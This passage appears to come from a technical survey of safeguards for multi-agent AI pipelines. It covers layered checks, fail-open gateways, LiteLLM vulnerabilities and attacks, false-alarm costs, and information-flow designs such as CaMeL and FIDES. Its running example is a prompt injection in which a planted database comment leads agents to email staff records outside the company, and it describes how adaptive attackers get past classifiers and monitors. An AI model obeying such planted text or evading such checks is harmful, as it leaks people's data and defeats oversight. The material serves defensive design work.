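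When Bayoumi and colleagues gave an attacking model ten attempts at each harmful request, the attack success rate against their layered defence rose from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. The layered defence still had the lowest attack success rate on both models, though on Llama its lead over a simple safety reminder was within the margin of error.

The fixed test also did not show a large difference between two simpler defences, one that reminded the model of its safety obligations and one that marked the user's text as data. On Llama, attacks from a fixed list succeeded 8.0% of the time against the reminder and 7.0% against the marking. With ten attempts, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%, so a builder who relied on the fixed test could have chosen the marking, which failed nearly twice as often.

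McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *STACK* (2025) that a staged attack can defeat a layered safeguard that did well against fixed attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues cite a similar result for individual defences from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which adaptive attackers defeated methods that had done well on fixed benchmarks. Measurements of overlap on a fixed set of attacks, including Yang's, therefore describe how checks fail when nobody is looking for attacks that all of them miss.

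### What makes checks fail differently

Checks are less likely to share a miss when they read different inputs. In Bayoumi and colleagues' defence, the final check has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context without the user's message, so the checker doesn't see what the attacker wrote to persuade the model. On Qwen's fixed test, adding a second protection to the input lowered attack success only from 20.3% to 18.3%, while adding this check on the answer lowered it to 9.7%. But the checker is the same model, and an attacker can ask for the answer in a form that the checker won't recognise as harmful. Auto mode also separates inputs, since its probe reads tool results, which its classifier did not read in the original design.

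Using different kinds of test also helps, as Yang's combinations of rules and judges show. For the salary request, a judging model could check the database row for instructions, and a coded rule could allow the email only to the address the user gave. Rewording the comment might get it past the judge, but the rule would still block the email because the outside address isn't Maria Lopez's. The rule wouldn't stop an agent from sending the records by another route. To find such gaps, a builder can list, for each attack, the checks that would examine some evidence of it, and count only those as layers against it.

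The case for hiding verdicts from the attacker is weaker. McKenzie and colleagues' main attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which component had blocked each request, while an attack prepared without contact with the target system succeeded 33% of the time. Hidden verdicts may not explain the whole difference, because the second attacker also could not test anything on the target. In a more controlled comparison, Bayoumi and colleagues hid every reply and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. Successful attacks on the layered defence fell from 48 to 41 out of 100 requests, which is within the margin of error.

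Hiding a verdict from the agent as well would make it less likely to comply, since agents in the ActPlane tests complied far more often when a block came with an explanation. In the salary request, the builder can avoid this trade-off by giving the mail agent a full explanation of the block, while the person who planted the row learns only that no email arrived.

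## What happens when the central check breaks down or is taken over?

When a central check stops responding, the pipeline either stops or keeps running unprotected, depending on a setting that the builder may never have examined. Two other failures are harder to notice. A misconfigured check can run without blocking anything, and an attacker who takes over the check can obtain its keys and read the traffic passing through it.

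### When the check can't answer

The content filter for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering." The reply arrives with status code 200, which normally indicates success, and only an error entry inside the reply shows that the filter didn't run properly.

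Microsoft advises applications to check for that entry. If it is present, the application can discard the reply, which in effect makes the filter fail closed. But a pipeline with several agents calls models from many places, and the code at each one has to check for the entry. The loss of protection can also be large. Azure's filter stopped more than half of the tool and memory attacks in Hossain and colleagues' GPT-5 tests, and during an outage the model itself would have been the only defense against them.

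MuleSoft chose the opposite default for a gateway that sends prompts and replies to Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's standalone screening service. If a call to that service fails or takes longer than five seconds, the gateway rejects the request. The owner can change the time limit to between 1 and 30 seconds, or set the gateway to let requests through when a call fails or times out.

Attackers can also exploit a time limit. If a judging model needs longer for long or confusing text, an attacker can plant a database row that makes it time out. A fail-open check would then pass the row to the database agent unchecked. A fail-closed check would stop the salary report, so the attacker could disrupt work but couldn't use the timeout to steal data. If the agent can email staff records, a late report is less harmful than a leak.

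Failing closed has a price that grows with the number of checks. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, and a check that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 of them. If every request has to pass ten such checks, and they fail independently, all ten work at once for only

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0%

of the month. At least one is down for the remaining 430 minutes, or just over seven hours.

| Arrangement, each check or service up 99.9% of the time | If it fails closed, work stops for | If it fails open, no check runs for |
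|---|---|---|
| One central check | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Ten independent checks, all on the path of every request | 7 hours 10 minutes | Practically never |
| Ten hooks that all ask one policy service | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Two independent copies of a central check, either of which can answer | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |

Distributing the checks therefore makes a complete loss of screening very unlikely, but each fail-closed check adds another place where work can stop. "Practically never" also overstates the protection, because for those seven hours one of the ten checks is missing, and it may be the only one that would have caught a particular attack.

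Real pipelines can do better or worse than these figures. Requests that go through only three of the ten checks are interrupted for about two hours a month, and a fault in the mail agent's check needn't stop a task that sends no mail. Ten checks that rely on the same judging model will tend to fail together, which shortens the total interruption if they fail closed but removes all the protection at once if they fail open. Three seconds is a best case for the two copies in the last row, because they may share software and settings, and one bad update could then stop both.

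### When the check runs with the wrong settings

Unlike an outage, a misconfigured central check may leave no errors behind. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a setting, like MAS-Guard's shadow mode, that makes a gateway log harmful content but let it through. If someone forgets to turn the setting off after a trial period, the log will fill with detections and look like that of a working check.

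A filter can also work on one path and not on another. An answer on Microsoft's support forum describes a filter that worked when a user called the model directly but didn't seem to be applied by the agent built on the same model. According to the answer, other users had reported much the same. This single unresolved case doesn't establish how common the fault is, but it shows why a successful test of the model is poor evidence that the filter works in the agent.

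A configuration fault can stop harmless work too. In April 2026, users on Microsoft's forum reported that the service was rejecting their requests because of an invalid filter policy. At least one worked around the problem by creating new filters.

The largest count of badly configured gateways comes from a scan of 3,074 installations of LiteLLM that anyone on the internet could reach. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to more than 100 model providers. The security company Wiz ran the scan, and Shriki (2026) reports it in *Off Guard*. About 295 of the installations (9.6%) required no login or accepted the master key that appears in LiteLLM's own examples. At the time, a gateway with no login configured gave every visitor administrator access. The scan couldn't cover gateways inside private networks, whose owners may be more careful or may rely on the network to keep strangers out.

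Operators can test for these faults by regularly sending a harmless imitation attack along every path and confirming that it doesn't arrive. This works better than reading the settings, which doesn't reliably reveal the faults.

### Why attackers want the gateway

A gateway holds the keys for every model provider a company uses. These keys work like passwords, and the provider bills the company for whatever anyone does with them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. The gateway also reads every prompt and reply that passes through it, and may be connected to internal tools. Wiz's data suggest that about a third of cloud environments contain the gateway LiteLLM, so a flaw in it gives attackers many targets.

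The traffic through a gateway is valuable in itself to whoever can read it. In October and November 2026, Amazon ran decoy servers that looked like services for calling AI models. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) recounts that AI agents run by a group of attackers began using the decoys as their model provider, and so sent Amazon their instructions, tool histories and notes on hundreds of targets. Anyone who captured the gateway in the salary pipeline could read the company's traffic in the same way.

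### LiteLLM in 2026

The first major incident of the year reached users through the software's distribution, not through a running gateway. On 24 March an attacker uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the poisoned versions searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that imitated the project's own. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner the project used on its own code.

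In August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the two releases may have exposed more than 2,100 organisations in forty minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Kubernetes Security* (2026). CloudSEK used a dataset built from roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured.

Over the following months, researchers and attackers found flaws in the gateway itself. The table lists five of them by CVE number, a public identifier for security flaws.

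| Flaw | What was wrong | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40217 | Code for custom guardrails could escape its restrictions | An administrator, or anyone who could become one |
| CVE-2026-42271 | A function for testing tool servers could run commands | A logged-in user, or anyone if combined with a flaw in another component |
| CVE-2026-59822 | The login check for tool connections accepted invalid credentials | Anyone who could reach the gateway |
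| CVE-2026-35029 | A permission check on changes to the settings was missing | Any account holder |
| CVE-2026-59823 | A user could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and expose provider keys | Any account holder |

The first flaw was in LiteLLM's custom safety checks, which administrators write in Python and the gateway runs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the gateway ran this code without filtering it, so whoever wrote a check could take control of the server with one plain command. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how an ordinary user could first become an administrator by exploiting two other flaws. Between 15 April and 24 May, attackers sent 569 requests to the page for testing custom checks on decoys run by the security company Zenity, according to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code*. Each request included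 a guessed master key and code to run.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added two LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. It added one in May (Paganini, 2026, *BerriAI LiteLLM*) and the other, CVE-2026-42271, in June (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*).

In August, Microsoft (2026) described a real takeover that probably began with the June flaw. The attackers read the provider keys, the master key and the database password from the memory of the gateway's process. They used the password to log in to the gateway's database and copy its records of models and user keys. They also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency, removed rival miners' software and left themselves a way back in.

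These attackers wanted credentials and computing power, and Microsoft doesn't describe any tampering with safety verdicts. But someone who can run commands as the gateway can probably also change its rules. In the salary pipeline, such an attacker could use this access instead of prompt injection to approve the email to the outside address, or to add that address after the message had passed the check.

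CVE-2026-59822, the flaw CISA listed in September, is a case of failing open by mistake. For connections to tools, LiteLLM accepted both its own keys and tokens that belonged to outside services such as GitHub. When a credential wasn't a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as an outside service's token without checking, and let the request continue. Shriki could therefore open a session with the single letter "a" as the credential. An intruder's options then depended on which tools the owner had opened to all users. If those included a database query tool, the intruder could have run queries without involving any AI model.

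MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, was published on 8 July. It rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 1.84.0 as the fix. CISA assessed the flaw the next day and recorded no exploitation. On 2 September, eight weeks after the record appeared, CISA confirmed attacks by adding the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws, as eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported. Wiz also saw attackers use the flaw against decoys.

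In October the security company Check Point published the last two flaws in the table. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) quotes an outside specialist who called them "familiar application security failures". Versions 1.83.9 and later contain the fixes, so anyone who had installed 1.84.0 because of the September warning was already protected from both.

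Amazon's November findings show attackers using agents to find LiteLLM, One API and similar tools, extract the provider keys, test them and pool those that worked. The attackers used some of the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the search. Their methods were mostly ordinary, such as trying default passwords and opening management pages that had no login. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that attempts against AI systems on Amazon's decoys rose by about 800% in six months. This figure covers only attempts, so the rise in successful attacks could be much smaller.

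LiteLLM may be no less secure than its competitors, despite its record. Popular open-source software attracts more researchers as well as more attackers, and flaws in a company's private gateway might never become public. But the year's events show that a gateway needs protection at least as strong as that of the systems behind it. Microsoft recommends treating a gateway as a top-tier store of secrets, keeping provider keys in a separate managed store, and giving each team its own key with a spending limit. An attacker who captured the gateway would then gain less, but could still read the traffic.

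### One gateway to patch, or many copies

Defenders of central checks can counter that, in the same year, a company with one gateway had only one installation to update after each warning and one log to search for signs of intrusion. Speed matters in these updates. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that Zenity's decoys recorded hundreds of attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw on the day the fix came out. A company that had built the same code into forty agents would have had to make forty updates that day.

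The March incident supports this argument better than it supports the case against gateways. Customers who ran the official gateway image were not affected, because the image specified the exact version of every component. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or had installed another package, such as an agent framework, that included it as a dependency. Some of them may not have known they had it. LiteLLM had to publish scripts that search a company's build records for the poisoned versions. Distributed checks have the same weakness if they all come from one package, since a single poisoned release can reach every copy.

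Copies that start out identical also tend to diverge, which engineers call configuration drift. One team postpones an update, another loosens a threshold after a false alarm, and a third launches an agent with no check at all. If each of ten copies independently has a 95% chance of receiving an update on time, the chance that all ten receive it on time is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The evidence for drift in AI checks comes from individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted how often local copies differ. Drift is possible in Foundry because a developer's agent guardrail replaces the one that a security team set on the model. Updates can also be incomplete. LiteLLM's developers needed several releases to fix the chain of flaws that Obsidian Security reported, and version 1.83.14 was the first to include all the fixes. An owner who installed one of the earlier releases could have believed the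 problem was solved.

Central management limits drift only if the central rules apply everywhere. Microsoft lets a builder define a content filter once and attach it to several model deployments, but someone still has to attach it. On Amazon's cloud, access rules can refer to a specific guardrail, according to AWS, so a company could refuse any model call that doesn't specify the approved one. A forgotten check would then cause an error on the first call instead of going unnoticed.

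### One policy, enforced locally

A builder can keep a single set of rules without making every request depend on a central service. Bellovin's distributed firewall already worked this way, and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets different programs load the same policy file. For the salary pipeline, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. The security team writes the rules in one place, gives them a version number and signs them cryptographically.
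2. The query tool and the sending tool each download the rules, verify the signature and keep a local copy.
3. Each tool checks its own calls against that copy. If the central server goes down, the tool continues with the last valid version.
4. Each tool reports its decisions and its version number to the centre, which can then list the copies that are out of date or have stopped reporting.

A 43-minute outage at the centre now delays rule changes without stopping work or removing any checks. If the security team withdraws Maria Lopez's permission to receive salary data during the outage, the sending tool will still allow salary data to be emailed to her. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same worry about reusing old verdicts. Giving the rules an expiry date limits the problem. If they expire after 24 hours, a short outage doesn't interrupt email, but a tool that has lost contact for a day stops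 sending it until it gets a fresh copy of the rules.

The arrangement suits coded rules better than judgements about meaning. A rule that allows email only to the address the user gave is a few lines long and can run anywhere. Running a copy of a large judging model at every tool takes a lot of computing power, so the model will often remain a central service with its own outages. During an outage, the builder can let the local rules decide low-risk calls alone and hold risky ones until the model is back. In the salary request, the query could go ahead, and the email would wait.

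Even with local copies, an attacker who takes over the centre could publish a rule that allows every recipient, and each tool would adopt it within minutes. The signature helps if the signing key is kept off the server that distributes the rules, because an attacker who controlled that server could then withhold updates but not forge them. Sending each new version to one tool first, and repeating the imitation attack there, would also catch a bad rule before it reached the other tools, whether it was written by an intruder or by a colleague by mistake.

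## What does checking every call cost?

Checking every call takes time and computing power, and it interrupts work. The interruptions are usually the biggest drawback, because a check that is nearly always right about a single call can still wrongly stop a large share of runs with many calls.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a harmless run passes through *n* checks, each with a false-alarm rate *p*, and the checks err independently. The chance that at least one of them interrupts the run is

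1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% with both stages and 8.5% with the first stage alone. A harmless run has about a 33% chance of being interrupted over 100 checks at the lower rate, and about a 59% chance over just ten checks at the higher one. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 checks, a builder needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

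*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect on AgentDojo. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 tasks with no attack and no model involved, which produced 339 outputs certain to be harmless, or about 3.5 per task. Fifteen injection detectors then screened the outputs, and a task counted as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. The last column below applies the formula to the average of 3.5 outputs.

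| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Tasks blocked, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 32% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula somewhat overestimates how many harmless tasks would be stopped, most of all for PIGuard. False alarms cluster in the same tasks because tasks differ in length and a detector that wrongly flags one kind of output tends to flag it repeatedly. PIGuard would still have stopped more than half of the harmless tasks. It gave its highest possible score to a tool result that contained only the message "Password updated."

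A detector that rarely flags ordinary writing can still flag many tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs. A builder therefore has to test a detector on the pipeline's own outputs. Formatting also affects false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from a set of outputs, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection.

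High false-alarm rates aren't inevitable. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the injections, whereas PIGuard caught 2.1%. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the detectors, so these detection rates are probably too high, but the false-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker.

A blocked call doesn't always end the task, because the agent can sometimes find another way. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested several defences on an agent that fixes software bugs. Fixed rules made 25.9% of harmless tool calls fail, and the share of tasks solved fell from 71.5% to 63.5%. When the guard model Llama Guard 4 checked every call, it refused 71.6% of harmless calls, and the agent solved one task out of 85. In the MAS-Guard tests, the guard model AgentDoG also roughly halved the share of harmless tasks completed.

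### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

If a person reviews each alarm, the builder also needs to know what share of alarms are real. This share is called precision:

*r*·*c* / (*r*·*c* + (1 − *r*)·*p*)

where *r* is the share of calls that are attacks, *c* is the share of attacks the check catches, and *p* is again its false-alarm rate. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls and 100 of them are attacks. A check that catches 90% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, raises 90 real alarms and about 4,000 false ones. Only one alarm in 45 is real. Improving the check until it caught every attack would add ten real alarms, while halving its false-alarm rate would remove about 2,000 false ones.

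*PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated the precision of the same detector at different attack rates. When injections made up 10% of inputs, 89% of its alarms were real. At 1% the figure was 43%, and at 0.1% it was 7%.

Published tests mostly understate the problem of false alarms because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations of these detectors. A simple detector trained for the paper scored an AUC of 0.879, which looks respectable, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true alarm.

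The share of alarms that are real also depends on the kind of harmless work a pipeline does. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of that detector's alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. A company whose agents routinely move money or change permissions would probably see a share closer to 3.9%.

With a stronger model as the judge, a larger share of alarms are real, but most are still false. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released set of instructions for a language model to judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. On AgentDojo sessions with a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of alarms would be real with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Reviewers who see two false alarms for every real one may start approving everything, as many Claude Code users did.

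### Delay and computing

One check takes between a fraction of a millisecond and almost nine seconds. The fastest checks in the table below are text-pattern rules, which *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed, and a policy check on actions in a cloud system, which *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) timed. *AgentRedBench* (2026) ran a small injection classifier on one core of an ordinary processor. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared a guard that writes out its reason with Llama Guard 3, which gives only a verdict.

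The slowest check is a guard agent, which works through several reasoning and verification steps before it reaches a verdict. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared a guard agent, AGrail, with the paper's own guard model, TS-Guard. The table also includes StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues' guard for single actions.

| Check | Time for one check | Time for 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Text-pattern rules | 0.24 milliseconds | 0.02 seconds |
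| Policy check on cloud actions | 12.4 milliseconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Small classifier | 39 milliseconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3, bare verdict | 0.15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| StepGuard | 0.60 seconds | 1 minute |
| TS-Guard | 1.36 seconds | 2 minutes 16 seconds |
| SAFETY SENTRY, with a written reason | 1.57 seconds | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| AGrail, a guard agent | 8.75 seconds | 14 minutes 35 seconds |

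Mou and colleagues describe the guard agent as about eight times slower than their guard model, but their reported timings give a factor of 6.4. AGrail was also much less accurate on AgentDojo's tool calls, despite the extra time. The hardware differed between studies, so small differences in the table are meaningless. But *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found the same broad ordering in tests with robot-like agents: practically no delay for pure rules, 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task for single guard models, and 7.6 to 22.8 seconds for designs that relied on more elaborate model reasoning.

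A delay matters more when the agent itself is fast. In the SAFETY SENTRY test, the agent took 3.75 seconds per step, so a guard that took 1.57 seconds made each step about 42% longer. StepGuard checked an average of 4.2 calls per task and added 2.5 seconds, about 7% of the total time. For short tasks like these, delay is a weak argument against checking every call.

Fast, inexpensive checks can still interrupt harmless work. The rules that broke a quarter of harmless calls in Joos and Pradel's test added almost no delay and no model fees, but one of them refused every command that used Python, which the agent needed constantly. AgentRedBench's small classifier looks better, with no false alarms on 110 realistic outputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%. That rate would interrupt about 94% of runs with 100 checks. A builder needs thousands of harmless examples to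 rule that out.

Computing costs are low for checks on tool calls. *StepShield* (2026) puts one verdict from a small judging model at $0.0003, or three cents for a run of 100 steps. Costs rise steeply when checks work at a finer level. AgentBouncer checks system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel, and an average software task made about 28,000 of them. Sending every system call to a judging model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

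### The case for one late check

*AgentDoG 1.5*, from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposes checking once, just before the agent's final reply. Long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls in sequence, and checking each one would make the agent noticeably slower. Agent frameworks offer different hooks for outside code, but the common frameworks all have one just before the reply, so the same design works almost everywhere. By then the guard can also read the whole record, which can reveal risks that no single step shows.

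A single late check also interrupts fewer harmless runs. If its false-alarm rate is 8.5%, it interrupts 8.5% of them, compared with 59% for ten such checks along the way. Each false alarm is worse for the user, though, because they lose the answer after the agent has done all the work.

The table shows how often an unsafe reply reached the user when the pipeline used the four-billion-parameter version of the guard. The last column shows how long the guard takes to produce an average verdict, which is the time to its first word plus the time for the rest.

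| Test | Cases | Unsafe replies without the check | With the check | Approximate time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 16 | 56% | 19% | 8.8 seconds |
| AgentHazard (theft of prompts) | 260 | 42% | 27% | 10.5 seconds |
| CIK-Bench (selected cases) | 35 | 94% | 43% | 7.9 seconds |

The check helped on all three tests, although more than a quarter of the AgentHazard replies were still unsafe. On CIK-Bench, Llama Guard 3 did about as well (40%) and took less than a tenth of a second. The results don't include a false-alarm rate, so they can't show how much harmless work the late check would block.

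A single late check also saves less time than it first appears to. *AgentDoG 1.5* emphasises that its guard produces its first word within a fraction of a second, but the guard then writes an analysis of several hundred words or word fragments along with its judgement. StepGuard, from the same laboratory, takes 0.6 seconds per call, so it could check 13 to 18 calls in the time this one check takes. The late check therefore saves time only on tasks with more calls than that, which are the tasks its developers had in mind.

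The main objection is that a check just before the final reply can't undo earlier actions. In the salary request, the staff records would already have been sent to the outside address. The tests avoid this problem by including only cases in which blocking the final reply could still prevent the harm. Many of CIK-Bench's original attacks do their damage earlier, so only 35 cases remained. The developers acknowledge the limitation and recommend adding permission rules, checks on selected tool calls, and human approval for risky actions.

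Even a much shorter delay can let an attack take effect. Joos and Pradel tested a monitor that judged events just after they happened and stopped the program responsible if it found a threat. Of 340 attacks, 24 still took full effect and another 37 took partial effect. In one case, the monitor correctly flagged the deletion of a password file, but the file was already gone.

### How to make frequent checks cheaper

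A pipeline can run fewer checks by skipping actions that seem unable to do harm. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested judging models that checked only the calls that would change something, which added 0.69 to 0.91 model calls per conversation. However, reads then go unchecked. In the salary request, the query for the full staff records would go through because it changes nothing, and the pipeline would have to stop the records when it checks the email.

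Even with so few checks, the judges in that test blocked 4.3% to 8.2% of harmless cases. Rules compiled from the same policy added no model calls and blocked no harmless cases, but someone had to derive them by hand.

AgentBouncer avoids calling the judging model for most decisions. It settled 96.7% of them with a fixed list of permissions and another 3.3% with verdicts stored earlier in the run. That left an average of 7.8 decisions per task for the judging model, at a cost of 0.4 cents. Attack success fell from 99.4% to 10.6%, and the agent solved as many harmless tasks as before. However, the average time per task rose from 60 to 108 seconds.

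Reusing verdicts let two attacks through. In one, the judging model had approved a harmless read of a single system file and extended that approval to the whole folder. A malicious tool later read another file there without a check. The stolen value was trivial, but a stored verdict could expose more sensitive data in the same way.

Another way is to let a cheap check decide the easy cases and send only the rest to an expensive one. Image recognition has long used this approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a 2001 example in which a fast first layer discarded most candidates. In the *StepShield* tests, free rules decided 74.2% of steps, which cut the judging model's bill by the same share. When the researchers made misbehaviour more common, the share sent onward rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. The rules therefore seem to decide most of the misbehaving steps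 too, so the saving is safe only if they decide them correctly.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) warns that stages that use little computing can be confidently wrong. The gate that Bayoumi and colleagues removed posed a similar danger. Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system that used far less computing than their single large classifier, with a first stage about a third the size of the second. Testers found successful attacks on the two-stage system after 33 hours on average, sooner than on the single classifier.

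A check that uses more compute isn't always better. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found groups of cases in which an expert model did worse on average than the lighter probe that was meant to rely on it. Their method consults the expert only when it predicts that the expert would improve the verdict. Over much of the range of compute budgets, this works better than the usual rule of consulting the expert whenever the probe is unsure.

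Running checks in parallel reduces delay but not computation. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs three model-based checks in parallel before each tool call. If three checks take 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, they take 2.2 seconds in sequence and 1.4 seconds in parallel. The builder pays for all three every time, because the system can no longer skip the others after a quick verdict from one. False alarms still add up across the checks. OpenAI's input guardrails reduce the delay further by running alongside the agent, but the agent may act before they finish.

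A builder can also make each false alarm less disruptive by returning a refusal to the agent instead of ending the run. Mou and colleagues compared the two responses on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and the same guard model in both cases.

| Response to an unsafe call | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
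| Return feedback to the agent | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback roughly doubled the work the agents completed, with almost no loss of security. It increased the text the agent read by 36%, and by 89% with a smaller model, though the agents also needed fewer steps. With the smaller model on Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the guard's full analysis as feedback and 26% when it received only a safety rating.

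This leniency lets a misled agent try again with some information about what to avoid. A limit on repeated refusals, like the one in Claude Code, reduces that risk. Agents also don't always recover from being blocked. In the *TACT-Bench* tests, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered only about 40% of the time after a judging model blocked it.

Recovery is easier when the check refuses something small. AgentBouncer denies a single system call, and the program receives an ordinary permission error. For example, a command that lists files may try to look up the owner's name and, if AgentBouncer denies the lookup, print the owner's number instead. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result. If such errors were independent, a run of 30 harmless tool calls would have a 65% chance of at least one wrongful denial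 and a 7% chance of at least one failed call.

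## Can limits on data and permissions replace filters?

Limits on data and permissions can replace filters when an attack depends on an action that the pipeline's owner can forbid in advance, such as emailing an address taken from a database comment. They don't help against harmful requests from the user or false statements in the data, and they make some legitimate tasks impossible.

Supporters of limits on data and permissions see the choice between one filter and many as secondary. A filter estimates whether text is hostile, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until it is misclassified. A structural limit restricts what the text can cause, however it is worded. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with earlier tests in which attackers got past a combination of two trained defences every time.

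### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels every value in a system and checks the labels before any action that has consequences. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES. Each label marks a value as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it.

In the salary request, the labels would work as follows:

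1. The user asks for average salaries to go to Maria Lopez. The software labels the whole request as trusted, including her address.
2. The database returns its rows. Employees can write in the comments field, so the query tool labels that field as untrusted. It labels the averages as readable by the user, Maria and the personnel office, and the staff records as readable only by the user and the personnel office.
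3. When a model or tool combines several values, the result takes the strictest label. Text based on trusted and untrusted values is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result.
4. Before the sending tool runs, a rule requires a trusted address and a message that every recipient may read. The outside address came from the comments field, so the rule blocks the email. The same rule would stop the staff records from going to Maria, which a ban on outside addresses would not.

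The software gives the model's output the strictest label on any of its inputs, without tracing which words influenced the output. The label therefore remains even after three agents reword the planted comment, as long as every handoff includes it.

Labeling data by its source combines a central policy with distributed enforcement. A security team writes the rules once, each tool labels data as it enters the pipeline, and a check runs at each risky call. The check at a sending tool, for example, doesn't need the whole transcript because the label records where the destination address came from.

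But untrusted labels spread quickly. If a model reads a single comment, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted, including Maria's address when it fills in the email, so the rule would block the legitimate email too. When Costa and colleagues added labels and rules to an ordinary agent, the share of harmless tasks it completed fell by half.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

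CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem with a design that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work without reading untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) catalogued design patterns for agents that resist prompt injection.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short Python program. For the salary request, a simplified version might be:

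```
averages = query_database("average salary by department")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these figures", averages)
send_email(to=maria_lopez, body=summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. The planted comment may reach the quarantined model, but it can't add a second email, because the program contains only one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program alerted a manager whenever an average exceeded a limit, a false figure could trigger or suppress the alert.

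A fixed plan isn't enough when the data supplies a detail of the action. If the program looked up Maria's address in a table that an attacker could edit, the attacker could redirect the email without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses these labels to allow or deny each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses the altered address as an example of what such a policy can block.

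FIDES lets the planner work one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted values, the software stores them and shows the planner only a variable name for each. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, ask a quarantined model to extract something from it, or open it. Opening it makes the planner's later decisions untrusted, so the rules block risky calls.

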